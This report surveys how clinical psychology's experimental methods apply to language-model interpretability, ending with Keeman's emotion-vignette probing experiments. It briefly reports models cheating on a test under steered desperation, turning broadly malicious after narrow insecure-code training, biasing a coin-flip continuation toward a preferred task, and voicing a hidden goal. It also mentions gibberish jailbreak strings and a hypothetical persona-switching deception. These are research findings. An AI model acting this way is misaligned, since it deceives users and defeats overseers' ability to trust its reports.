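# Applying Clinical Psychology's Experimental Methods to Language Model Representations

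## What would a clinical science of AI psychology study?

A clinical science of AI psychology would study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with methods that clinical psychologists developed for people. A researcher picks a psychological property such as anxiety, writes texts that should evoke it and closely matched texts that should not, and compares the model's responses. Unlike a psychologist with a patient, the researcher can also read and change the numbers the model computes while producing a response. The field is young, and most of its experiments so far concern emotion.

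*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) illustrates the kind of problem a clinical science of AI psychology would study. In its example, a kitchen table is set for two, as usual. One plate is untouched and the coffee is cold. Across from the woman's seat are a man's photo and a small urn. Human readers recognise grief at once, although no word in the passage names an emotion. A program that counts emotional words finds only "cold", which describes the coffee. A language model may compute something that corresponds to the loss, or it may respond only to words like "devastated". If it responds only to such words, earlier reports of "emotion circuits", which rest on texts full of them, describe a vocabulary detector. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, designed an experiment to distinguish these two possibilities.

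### The model as the subject

Three lines of work share this vocabulary. In the first, many developers build AI systems that assess or treat people. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) sets requirements for these systems that would apply to any clinical instrument: reasoning a clinician can check, fairness across groups of patients, and known ways of failing. The patient is human, and the model's workings matter only insofar as they affect the assessment.

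Other researchers use models in place of human participants. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment in which psychologists told two models to play an adult from the United States or South Korea and measured the resulting personality. GPT-4 reproduced the known differences between the countries, but GPT-3.5 did not. A more ambitious proposal is to pilot psychological treatments on models before trials in patients. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric language, or try to put them into states that resemble a disorder, and asked what such work could show about people. They conclude that, for now, researchers should treat the result of such a pilot as the model's prediction of how patients would respond.

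This report covers work that studies the model itself as the subject. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an outside psychiatrist's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, based on about twenty hours of sessions. The assessment appeared in the model's system card, the technical document released with it. Fukui (2026), in *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?*, believes no major developer had included such an assessment before.

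In this kind of work, researchers learn something about a model even when it doesn't match people. For example, a model might organise grief and rage in a way that no theory of human psychology predicts, which would make it a poor stand-in for a patient. The same experiment can also be used to study people. If GPT-4 scores high on an anxiety questionnaire after reading a story about an ambush, a researcher might offer the result as evidence about anxious people or about GPT-4, and the two claims need different support.

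### What "clinical" adds

Experimental psychology already supplies hypotheses and controls. Clinical psychology adds an interest in what goes wrong in an individual and what would help.

A clinical science of AI psychology would start with impairment. *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares the six definitions of mental disorder that the DSM, the American diagnostic manual, has given since 1980. The recent ones require a clinically significant disturbance in cognition, emotion regulation or behaviour that reflects an underlying dysfunction, usually with distress or disability. Jerome Wakefield objected in 1992 that the manual never said what a dysfunction was. On his account, a person has a disorder when an internal mechanism fails to perform the function it evolved for and the failure harms them by the standards of their society.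 The manual also excludes expectable responses to a loss, so a model that registers grief in response to a loss has not shown a clinical problem on that basis alone. A clinician would want to know whether the response continues after the situation that prompted it has passed, or disrupts something the model otherwise does well.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a machine. A model has no evolved functions, and whether anything can harm it is an open question, which Schulz and Scheuber set aside. They suggest that experimenters can ask a more modest question, whether an input changed an ability (what the model can do when a task calls for it) or a disposition (what it does when its abilities are intact). A questionnaire score alone is not enough to determine whether either one changed.

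Clinicians also standardise their assessments. Every patient answers the same items under the same scoring rules, and the clinician compares the total with a population norm or with the patient's own earlier functioning. For example, the state scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory has twenty items, with score ranges that indicate low or high anxiety in people. No such norms exist for models, but Schulz and Scheuber point to an identical copy of the model that did not go through the experience as a baseline, which clinicians have never had for their patients.

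A score or diagnosis doesn't fully describe a person's problem. *Is diagnosis enough to guide interventions in mental health?* (Macneil, Hasty and colleagues, 2012) points out that two people with the same diagnosis can have few or no symptoms in common. Clinicians therefore write a case formulation, an account of why this person has this problem now. One popular scheme covers the presenting problem, what predisposed the person to it, what triggered it, what maintains it, and the person's strengths. According to *A new conception and subsequent taxonomy of clinical psychological problems*, clinical psychologists seldom diagnose but often write formulations, which they treat as hypotheses that should direct therapy. A formulation for a model might identify what in its training led to a behaviour, which turn in the conversation triggered it, and what in the model's own replies sustains it.

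A known weakness of formulation is that two clinicians may formulate the same case differently. Fukui shows how this could happen with a model. The psychiatrist who assessed Claude Mythos Preview used the language of unconscious conflict to describe a compulsion to perform. A cognitive-behavioural therapist might see a belief that self-worth depends on competence, and a clinician working from the DSM might record perfectionism. Each description would lead to different follow-up questions.

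The last addition is intervention, where the study of models has an advantage. Keido Labs, Keeman's laboratory, describes a sequence that starts with a clinical construct such as attachment or cognitive distortion. Researchers then use stimuli and experiments to study the model's internals, suppress or amplify what they find, and score the resulting behaviour on clinical rubrics.

### From behaviour to internals

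The first psychological experiments on language models studied only behaviour. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) named the field and defined it as the study of relations between inputs and outputs. An experimenter predicts how a model with a certain construct would behave differently from a model without it, then looks for controls that rule out other explanations. Hagendorff and colleagues focused on behaviour because it is what users encounter, and because behavioural methods work on models of any size and on commercial models whose internals are secret. They kept this work separate from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain behaviour by the computations inside a network. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) urged machine psychologists to combine the two. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did so at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion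 Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. A commentary from the Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, *how emotions affect llms*, took their experiments as support for "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" in models. Secrecy still limits outside researchers mostly to smaller models whose developers have released the weights, the numbers set during training.

### How researchers look inside a model

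A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model Keeman studied, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per token; Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block transforms each position separately. Neither block overwrites the list. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as a sum, which in words is:

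new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call the list of numbers at one layer and position an activation. The activation at "urn" can carry information about the untouched plate because attention has brought that information forward from earlier tokens. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a probability for every possible next token.

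Developers train a language model in two stages. First, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing, which yields a base model. Post-training then teaches it to produce the replies of one character, usually a helpful assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's novel. They expect emotion to matter already in the first stage, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, and the model needs to represent that difference to predict the text well. If researchers also find a pattern in the base model, they can conclude that post-training did not create it.

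Experiments on activations can support different claims depending on the tool. The weakest is that the activations contain some information. A stronger claim is that the model uses that information. Showing that the model needs it takes separate evidence.

**Probes.** A probe tests whether a distinction, such as emotional versus neutral, is present in a model's activations. The researcher collects activations from labeled texts and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, usually with a weighted sum of the activation values. Scoring the classifier on texts held back from training is essential because, with 2,048 values per text and only a hundred or so texts, a weighted sum can almost always separate the training examples, whatever the labels mean.

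The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a random emotional text gets a higher score than a random neutral one. Suppose a probe gives three emotional texts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three neutral texts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The emotional text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would average 0.5. The AUROC depends only on how the texts are ranked, so it doesn't change with the cutoff for calling a text emotional. In this example, a cutoff of 0.5 would misclassify two of the six texts, and a cutoff of 0.35 would misclassify one. A perfect 1.0 means that every emotional text outscored every neutral one, which with only six texts would happen by chance one time in twenty.

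Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

**Activation patching and steering** test whether a model uses the information in its activations. In patching, the researcher runs the model on two texts, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and checks whether the output changes. If an activation from a story about rage moves the model's answer on a neutral story toward "rage", then something in the copied activation was enough to cause the shift. In steering, the researcher adds a fixed direction to the activations, so the test needs no second run. For example, what Sofroniew and colleagues call an emotion vector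 is the average activation over many stories about one emotion minus the average over all emotions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which a probe was accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. Steering can also damage the model, so careful researchers check that unrelated abilities are intact.

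In **ablation**, the researcher removes a component to find out whether the model needs it, much like a lesion study in neuroscience. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes two common ways to do this: setting the component's values to zero, or replacing them with their average over many texts.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and ablation can disagree about which components matter. Suppose a model answers "neutral" when a total is below zero, and two components each contribute −½, for a total of −1. Deleting either one leaves −½, so the answer stays the same. Patching in a value of +1 for either one from an emotional text raises the total to +½, which changes the answer. Each component is therefore sufficient to change the decision though neither is necessary for it, and a researcher who ran only one of the two tests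 would miss one of these facts.

Ablating a single direction can also leave the same information available in other directions. Researchers often delete the direction a probe found, see no drop in performance, and conclude that the model did not need the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after the deletion, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. Jiang then repeatedly fitted a probe and deleted what it read, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. Representations that had seemed unimportant turned out to support most of the model's performance on the task. This seems a serious reason to doubt any claim that a model "does not need" an emotional signal, and even repeated deletion removes only the information that a weighted sum can read.

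**Sparse autoencoders.** The tools above require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder proposes candidate features. Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. A person or, often, another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature and guesses a name for it, such as "grief". Joshi and colleagues note that automatic descriptions of features can score well even on random structure, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts a feature as scientifically useful only once an intervention has supported its label.

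Results from any of these interventions hold for the texts and the measure of behaviour that the researcher chose. A case formulation requires a further claim about a single case, such as whether a particular conversation would have gone differently if a certain activation had been lower. Joshi and colleagues put such claims on the highest rung of their ladder of causal claims and consider them largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

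## Why bring psychology into interpretability?

An interpretability researcher can find a direction in a model's activations, show that changing it changes the output, and still not know what the direction represents. Advocates of a clinical science of AI psychology think psychologists can help, because psychologists have always had to infer what they were measuring from indirect evidence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

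1. Models contain representations of psychological concepts, and these representations affect behaviour.
2. Interpretability tools find such structure but don't settle which construct it corresponds to.
3. Psychologists have procedures for testing identifications of this kind.
4. So those procedures should improve claims about models.

The conclusion is fairly modest, since it could hold even if models have no minds and work differently from people. It depends on whether the borrowed procedures work on a subject nobody designed them for, and on whether researchers use them properly.

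### Representations that affect behaviour

There is good evidence that models represent and use psychological concepts. In work on emotion vectors, the Luo Lab recounts, Claude began to cheat on a test when researchers increased the activations for desperation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, collects several results on character traits. Templeton and colleagues found features in a Claude model that are active when people in the training text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic, and adding one of these features to the activations made the assistant behave the same way. Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. One feature, which they called "toxic persona", controlled the change more than any other, and it was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in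 ordinary text.

A model has to represent sarcasm to predict what sarcastic people write, so finding the representation is no surprise. The steering results show that the same representation also helps produce the assistant's own sarcasm. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which representations that come from human text may be easier for researchers to interpret than those that arise during post-training. If so, the examples found so far make models look more human than they are.

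### From a direction to a construct

"Toxic persona" is a researcher's summary of the texts on which a feature is active. The feature might represent malice, a wish to sabotage the user, or general sarcasm, all of which Marks and colleagues list as explanations of why a person might slip security flaws into someone's code. Steering with the feature doesn't show which one it represents, since any of the three could make the output more harmful. Emotional keywords raise the same problem, which Keeman wrote the story of the untouched plate to avoid. A probe that separates sad texts from neutral ones may be detecting grief or just vocabulary. Even with a better probe, a researcher would need texts that fit one explanation but not the others, such as a sincere message from a malicious character and a sarcastic one from a kind character.

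Experimental psychologists write such texts routinely, and language researchers have already shown that the practice works for models too. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) explain why it was necessary. The probability a model gives a sentence depends on grammar, but also on word frequency, length and plausibility, so researchers can't tell whether a model has learned English grammar just by checking whether it gives grammatical sentences higher probability. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as likely because its words are more common.

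The remedy is a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the property of interest. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. A model might also just prefer "are" everywhere, so experimenters cross two factors, a singular or plural subject with a singular or plural verb. One way to score the result is:

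agreement effect = [log P(are | keys) − log P(is | keys)] − [log P(are | key) − log P(is | key)]

A blanket preference for "are" adds the same amount to both brackets and cancels out, leaving only a preference that changes with the subject. In experiments of this type, GPT-2 favoured the grammatical verb in all but a few cases.

Controls of this kind can still fail. Futrell and Mahowald note that models are sometimes "right for the wrong reasons". They point out that a program that only counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, because the set doesn't control for how common those sequences are. Psychologists can therefore contribute the habit of asking what else could have produced a score. This habit applies to models as well as humans, and it seems to be the strongest reason to bring psychology into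 interpretability.

### How AI researchers use psychology now

In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI researchers draw on psychology. They started with 25,843 papers from seven leading AI venues, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, and kept the 3,962 that mention language models in the title or abstract. They looked up each paper's references in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic work. About a quarter of the papers, 1,006, cited at least one work that the database classes as psychology and not as computer science. Together these papers cited 2,544 such works. A clustering algorithm used titles and abstracts to group the AI papers into eight topics and the psychology works into six.

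The two most cited areas of psychology were psychometrics and decision-making (grouped as one area) and the neural and cognitive mechanisms of learning, with about equal numbers of citations. Language came next, followed by emotion, morality and culture. Education and the study of mental health and therapy received far fewer citations. Jiang and colleagues also counted citations by theory, using GPT-4.1 to judge which theories each psychology paper involved. Dual-process theories, which divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation, had 434 citations. Cognitive behavioural therapy, the most cited clinical framework, had 51, and the DSM had 33.

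Even these few clinical citations mostly concern human patients. One team used cognitive behavioural therapy to simulate patients for trainee therapists, and another used the DSM to help a model interpret psychological interviews. The main exception is Erving Goffman's theory of stigma, which has 34 citations. Researchers have used it to test whether models stereotype people by their names. The survey's recommendations also tend to focus on people. Its experts list the biopsychosocial model, which explains illness by biological, psychological and social causes together, as a neglected framework, but they suggest using it to tailor a model's replies to its users.

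Citation counts measure influence only roughly. The list of the ten most cited psychology papers begins with two on statistics for agreement between raters, by Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen, and an AI researcher may cite these only to report that annotators labelled the data consistently. The clinical count may be too low, because the survey left out venues for human-computer interaction, where much clinical work appears. Jiang and colleagues also suspect that privacy rules and the slow collection of human data discourage AI researchers from clinical topics, though neither would hinder a study of a model. Finally, the survey covers language-model research in general, so it supports the claim of a gap in interpretability only indirectly.

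The part of the survey that bears most on the argument concerns misuse. Jiang and colleagues examined how AI papers use theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people, and describe four common errors without counting how often each occurs:

- **Overgeneralising a concept.** Some papers treat the Sally-Anne task and the Ice Cream Van task as equivalent. In the first, a child must see that someone holds a false belief about the world. The second requires reasoning about one person's belief about another person's belief, which is a harder ability.
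- **Citing only the famous studies.** Papers return to the 1978 question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, when a 2004 scale of graded tasks for children would suit research on how an ability develops in stages.
- **Misreading findings.** Some papers cite studies of infants' gaze to suggest that models have an implicit theory of mind, without mentioning that psychologists dispute whether the gaze reflects more than attention.
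- **Citing second-hand.** Researchers rely on summaries by other AI researchers, so one misreading can spread through a whole literature.

These errors weaken the argument that psychologists' good procedures will improve claims about models. A researcher can borrow a test's name without the controls that made it informative. Jiang and colleagues observe that the tasks AI researchers build to stand in for psychological phenomena often have no validation. They also describe after-the-fact explanations. For example, a researcher may explain a model's output by analogy with human attention, although attention in a model is a fixed calculation of similarity scores and the analogy doesn't predict what the model will do next. They propose stating the psychological hypothesis before the experiment, using established measures where possible, and involving psychologists from the start.

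Keido Labs describes the gap more starkly, saying that interpretability researchers have "extraordinary tools" but "no clinical psychology framework", while psychologists have 150 years of validated constructs but can't look inside models. The claim about interpretability researchers broadly fits the citation data, but the description is generous to psychology, whose constructs are often disputed. Keido Labs is also a small laboratory with a stake in the argument, because it publishes a set of clinical texts for this research, scores models on its own platform, and considers its methodology as much a contribution as its findings. *Bridging Minds and Machines* (2025), a review of AI and cognitive science, offers some outside support, since it too finds only "limited convergence" between psychological and computational work on emotion.

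### The Persona Selection Model

Matched controls would be useful even if models were nothing like people. But a psychologist who looks for a clinical construct such as attachment or perfectionism in a model assumes that traits that go together in people also go together in models, and that assumption needs justification.

The Persona Selection Model, a theory from Marks and colleagues, would give one reason to bring psychology into interpretability. It holds that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many people and fictional characters, called personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. Anthropic wrote when announcing the theory that, as a consequence, human-like behaviour "appears to be the default".

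The formal statement in *the persona selection model* treats post-training as updating on evidence. The base model has a probability for each hypothesis h about what kind of character the Assistant is. Training it to give output y to input x raises the hypotheses that predicted y and lowers the rest, as in Bayes' rule:

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) × P(h)

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the model initially assigns a 95% probability to the Assistant being conscientious and 5% to it being malicious. Suppose also that a conscientious programmer would write insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of unrequested insecure code, the weights are 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the probability of malice rises from 5% to about 72%. If the user had instead asked for insecure code, say for a lesson on security, and either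 character would comply 90% of the time, the example would favour neither hypothesis and the probability of malice would stay at 5%.

Both patterns occur in real models. Models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people, but this effect disappeared when the prompts in the training data asked for insecure code. Researchers also trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that there were 38 American states. In both cases, the models seem to have generalized from the training text to the kind of person who would write it.

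The theory predicts that narrow training will shift a model towards the traits of a character who would produce the training examples. It would count against the theory if training on insecure code made models worse at geography but no more hostile, or if asking for the code made no difference. Marks and colleagues say it would also count against it if models behaved very differently from any human or fictional character, or if their internal representations of the Assistant had nothing in common with those of other characters. The evidence so far favours the theory on this last point. Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other personas, and the same direction already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people.

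Some model behaviour looks like a counterexample to the theory. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, answered that it is incorrect, and then apologised. Certain strings of gibberish make models comply with harmful requests, although no character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the limits of the underlying network. An author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too, and we learn nothing about the characters from the mistake. This explanation is plausible, but the more odd behaviour the theory's proponents attribute to the network's limits, the harder the theory is to refute. They could make it easier to test by saying in advance which oddities they would explain this way, for instance those that fade as models become more capable.

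In a harder case, Marks and colleagues wrote the beginning of a user's message, which promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. They had the model continue the message from the point where the result would appear. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the experiment, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. So the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Perhaps its traits carry over to every character the model plays, or perhaps the network has acquired preferences of its own. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and an interview with the Assistant wouldn't either.

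Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains. They did not find that the theory became a weaker guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they expect that further post-training could teach models goals that belong to no character. Some new representations appear during post-training. They made up less than 1% of features in one study, but such features often relate to refusals and to questions about the model's own emotions, which are topics a clinician would want to ask about.

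Even if the theory is right, it only gives psychologists a reason to try human constructs on models, and each construct still needs its own test. A model learns its characters from text, so traits will go together in the Assistant as they do in writing about people, which includes a lot of fiction, some of it about machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover.

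### Functions that have no human name

Researchers who rely on human categories may miss functions that only models have. Marks and colleagues give an example, though for another purpose. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who knows the answer and lies. Or it might usually play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, when asked about the Olympics. The system misleads the user either way, but in the second case neither character lies. A researcher who searched the activations for dishonesty might then find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model was being honest.

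The same worry applies to labels that seem to fit. A direction called "desperation" may keep the model working towards a goal when the permitted options run out. If so, the label could lead researchers to expect other features of human desperation, such as muddled thinking, that may be absent in the model.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) point out in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that tests designed for people can lead researchers to credit an AI system with an ability it lacks or to miss one it has. They propose borrowing from comparative cognition, the study of animal minds, whose researchers have long worked with subjects that human tests don't suit. In practice, this means treating "desperation" or "dishonesty" as one hypothesis among several and looking for situations in which a rival hypothesis predicts something different.

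This answers only part of the objection. An experiment can show that "persistence under constraint" fits better than "desperation", but only if somebody has thought of that alternative. Sparse autoencoders help a little, but people or models still name their features using the same human vocabulary.

### Similar output, different mechanism

Critics of psychological work on models also argue that a model can match human behaviour without working as humans do. They often use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Several responses to Futrell and Mahowald's article make this argument. Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, hold that the probabilities a model assigns to words can't by themselves explain how people predict language. Resnik (2026),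 in *Are Language Models Models?*, finds the comparison with human cognition inadequate at all three levels and prefers to call language models tools. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, describes the underlying disagreement between researchers who accept a simulation because its results match human data and those who also want to know how it produced them, since a flawed procedure can give correct results.

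Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, give a reason to doubt that language models learn language as humans do. They reviewed experiments comparing how models learn real languages and "impossible" ones with unnatural structures. They concluded that models often learn both equally well, and that the impossible languages they struggle with are more complex or random. This contradicts Futrell and Mahowald's suggestion that models, like infants, find real languages easier to learn. Testing models only on real languages would not have revealed this difference between models and infants.

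Futrell and Mahowald reply that different architectures can converge on similar representations, as vision networks and the brain's visual system appear to have done in some respects. They add that such parallels at least suggest hypotheses about the brain. A simpler reply is that interpretability studies the model itself, so a mechanism unlike the human one can still be studied. Interpretability researchers can also examine the process directly, as Flórez Sánchez's more demanding camp asks.

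The objection still applies when a researcher borrows a human explanation along with a human construct. For example, a therapist may expect avoidance to maintain a person's anxiety, because someone who avoids what they fear never learns that it is safe. A model whose weights stay fixed during a conversation doesn't learn in that way, so the expectation has no obvious basis even if the model's replies look both anxious and avoidant. The results on impossible languages suggest that including situations where a human and a model ought to differ is a useful precaution.

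### Psychology's own troubles

The last objection is that psychology may be a poor place to look for rigour. Many of its published findings have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, and critics say its theories are often too vague to refute. The linguists Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz raised this objection against Futrell and Mahowald, whom they accused of wanting to turn linguistics into a niche within psychology. They quoted the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl, who complained in 1978 that theories in his field come and go because of "baffled boredom" and that knowledge does not accumulate.

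Futrell and Mahowald (2026) respond in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that this is a "sneering dismissal" of a productive field, and they point to the record of experiments on models. One line of work studies filler-gap dependencies, the link between a question word and the place it belongs to, such as "what" and the missing object in "What did she buy?" The first study of these in neural language models appeared in 2018. Other researchers challenged it, refined the methods and built on the open data, and the work was still going in 2025. Psychology's experimental methods produced cumulative results in this case, whatever problems the field has.

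Models also make part of the replication problem easier. Anyone can rerun an experiment on the same weights with the same texts, and can write hundreds of new texts to see whether the result holds, whereas a clinical researcher would need to recruit new patients.

However, repeating experiments does not fix a loosely defined theory, and the example from linguistics may make the clinical project look more promising than it is. Everyone agrees that "The keys are" is right and "The keys is" is wrong, so researchers who disagree about the mechanism can still agree on whether the model passed. Clinical psychologists have no comparable standard for anxiety, and they still argue over what a disorder is. A hundred experiments on a model's "anxiety" could produce results as consistent as those on filler-gap dependencies and still all measure something other than anxiety.

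## Does the model register an emotion or only its name?

A probe that separates sentences like "I am furious about this" from neutral ones may be detecting anger or only the word "furious". Both explanations predict the same score, so testing more sentences of this kind wouldn't show which is correct. Keeman compares such a probe to a depression screener that detects only patients who say "I am depressed".

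The confound also affects later work that uses the probe. If a vector made from texts about "desperate" people changes a model's behaviour, the change could come from a representation of desperation or of the words that usually surround "desperate". To tell these apart, researchers need texts that convey an emotion without naming it.

### Writing about rage without the word

Clinical psychologists already write texts that convey an emotion without naming it, partly because patients often describe a situation and leave out how they felt. Keeman cites a set of short stories for which human readers picked the intended emotion more than 80% of the time. Keeman also cites research on post-traumatic stress in which scripts with no emotion words produced distinct bodily reactions.

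Keeman wrote 96 such vignettes for the experiment in *Whether, Not Which*. They cover the eight primary emotions in Robert Plutchik's theory at their most intense (rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance), with three topics per emotion and four stories per topic. Keeman's rules barred emotion words, phrases that express a sentiment and descriptions of anyone's inner state. The topics vary so that a probe can't identify grief just by detecting death. Some of the grief stories, for example, are about a ruined career or the end of a relationship.

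Each vignette has a matched neutral control. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), a later paper on an enlarged set of these stories, gives an example. A father has thrown his papers on the floor. His daughter's college fund is empty, and his brother signed six withdrawals over nine months, each just small enough to avoid being reported. The week of the last withdrawal, the brother sat at this same table and advised him to save more for his daughter. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the control, the father has sorted the papers on the table. The fund has grown by four percent, the brother is a co-signer on the account, and the six transactions are automatic deposits. The father checks his phone and updates a spreadsheet.

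The vignette has 82 words and the control 81, and neither contains a word for anger. Both mention a father, a brother, a daughter, a phone and a bank statement, so a probe that detected only family or money would give them similar scores.

### A perfect score in six models

Keeman ran these texts through the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt asked which emotion the text conveyed, and Keeman recorded the activation at the colon after "Answer", just before the model would name the emotion. Keeman then tested whether a probe at each layer could separate the vignettes from the controls.

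The probes reached an AUROC of about 1.000 in all six models, within the first 9 to 38% of layers. This took 3 of 32 layers in the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and 6 of 16 in the base Llama-3.2-1B, the slowest model. Base models did as well as tuned ones, so the distinction does not depend on post-training.

The prompt may have been a problem because it began with two worked examples that did contain emotion words. Keeman therefore repeated the test without examples on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, and the AUROC was still 1.000.

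Keeman also worried that the vignettes were simply livelier than the controls. To check, he wrote 24 vivid but unemotional texts on subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and a morning market. They average about 105 words, against 116 for the vignettes. A probe trained on the vignettes and controls gave these texts a mean probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes. The highest probability for any of the new texts was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat.

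This rules out the idea that the probe responds to sensory detail alone, at least in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the only model Keeman tested this way. The contrast between 0.04 and 0.999 is less informative than it looks, because the probe had trained on the vignettes that scored 0.999, while the vivid texts were new to it. A larger difficulty is that Keeman removed human stakes, relationships, urgency and danger from the vivid texts along with emotion. He also describes the original neutral controls as comparatively flat and procedural, and many of the vivid texts are about procedures too. A probe that separated stories in which something goes badly wrong from accounts of how things normally work would give much the same scores.

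The timing also does not quite fit Keeman's argument that the model separates vividness from emotion in the same layers where detection reaches its ceiling. In this model, detection reached its ceiling at layer 4, but the mean for the vivid texts fell below 0.17 only by layer 7 and reached 0.04 at layer 10. A perfect score on the matched pairs evidently did not require the cleaner distinction that appears later.

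### Transfer between the two kinds of text

In his other test, Keeman trained probes on one kind of text and tried them on another. The texts with emotion words were 80 descriptions from crowd-enVENT, a collection in which people recruited online describe events that made them feel a particular emotion. None of the 80 is neutral, so these probes must have been sorting texts into the eight emotions, which is harder than telling emotional texts from neutral ones.

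Probes trained on the keyword-rich texts scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on the vignettes, depending on the model, and probes trained on the vignettes scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on the keyword-rich texts. A probe that had learned only emotion words would find none in the vignettes and should score about 0.5. This seems to be the strongest evidence in Keeman's first paper against the keyword explanation, because the two sets have different authors and styles. They could still share subject matter, though. If the grief stories in both sets tend to involve death and the terror stories tend to involve attackers, a probe could transfer by detecting those subjects.

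In every model, probes trained on vignettes and tested on keyword-rich texts did better than probes trained and tested the other way round, by 1.5 to 11.4 points. Keeman concludes that vignettes yield a purer emotion signal. But the keyword-rich texts are easier to classify, so any reasonable probe should do better on them. A fairer comparison is how many points a probe loses on each set when it is trained on the other set instead of the same one. In the four larger models, Keeman's figures imply a loss of about 4 to 5 points on the keyword-rich texts and about 5 to 7 points on the vignettes, so most of the asymmetry in those models reflects the difficulty of the test texts. Keeman's reading is more convincing for the two smallest models, where a clear gap remains.

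### A larger set of stories

With only four stories per emotion and topic, Keeman's first set was too small for some analyses. He estimated that his tests of whether stories about the same emotion cluster together, whatever their topic, had only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size he observed. In April 2026 he released AIPsy-Affect, an English-language set of 480 texts that includes the original ones. It has four parts, which machine-learning researchers call splits:

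- 192 vignettes at peak intensity, covering eight emotions in six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal, medical failure and caring for a relative.
- 192 neutral controls, one for each vignette.
- 48 vignettes of moderate intensity, in which the stakes are lower or the situation is ambiguous.
- 48 vivid texts without emotion, about subjects like a lathe cutting brass.

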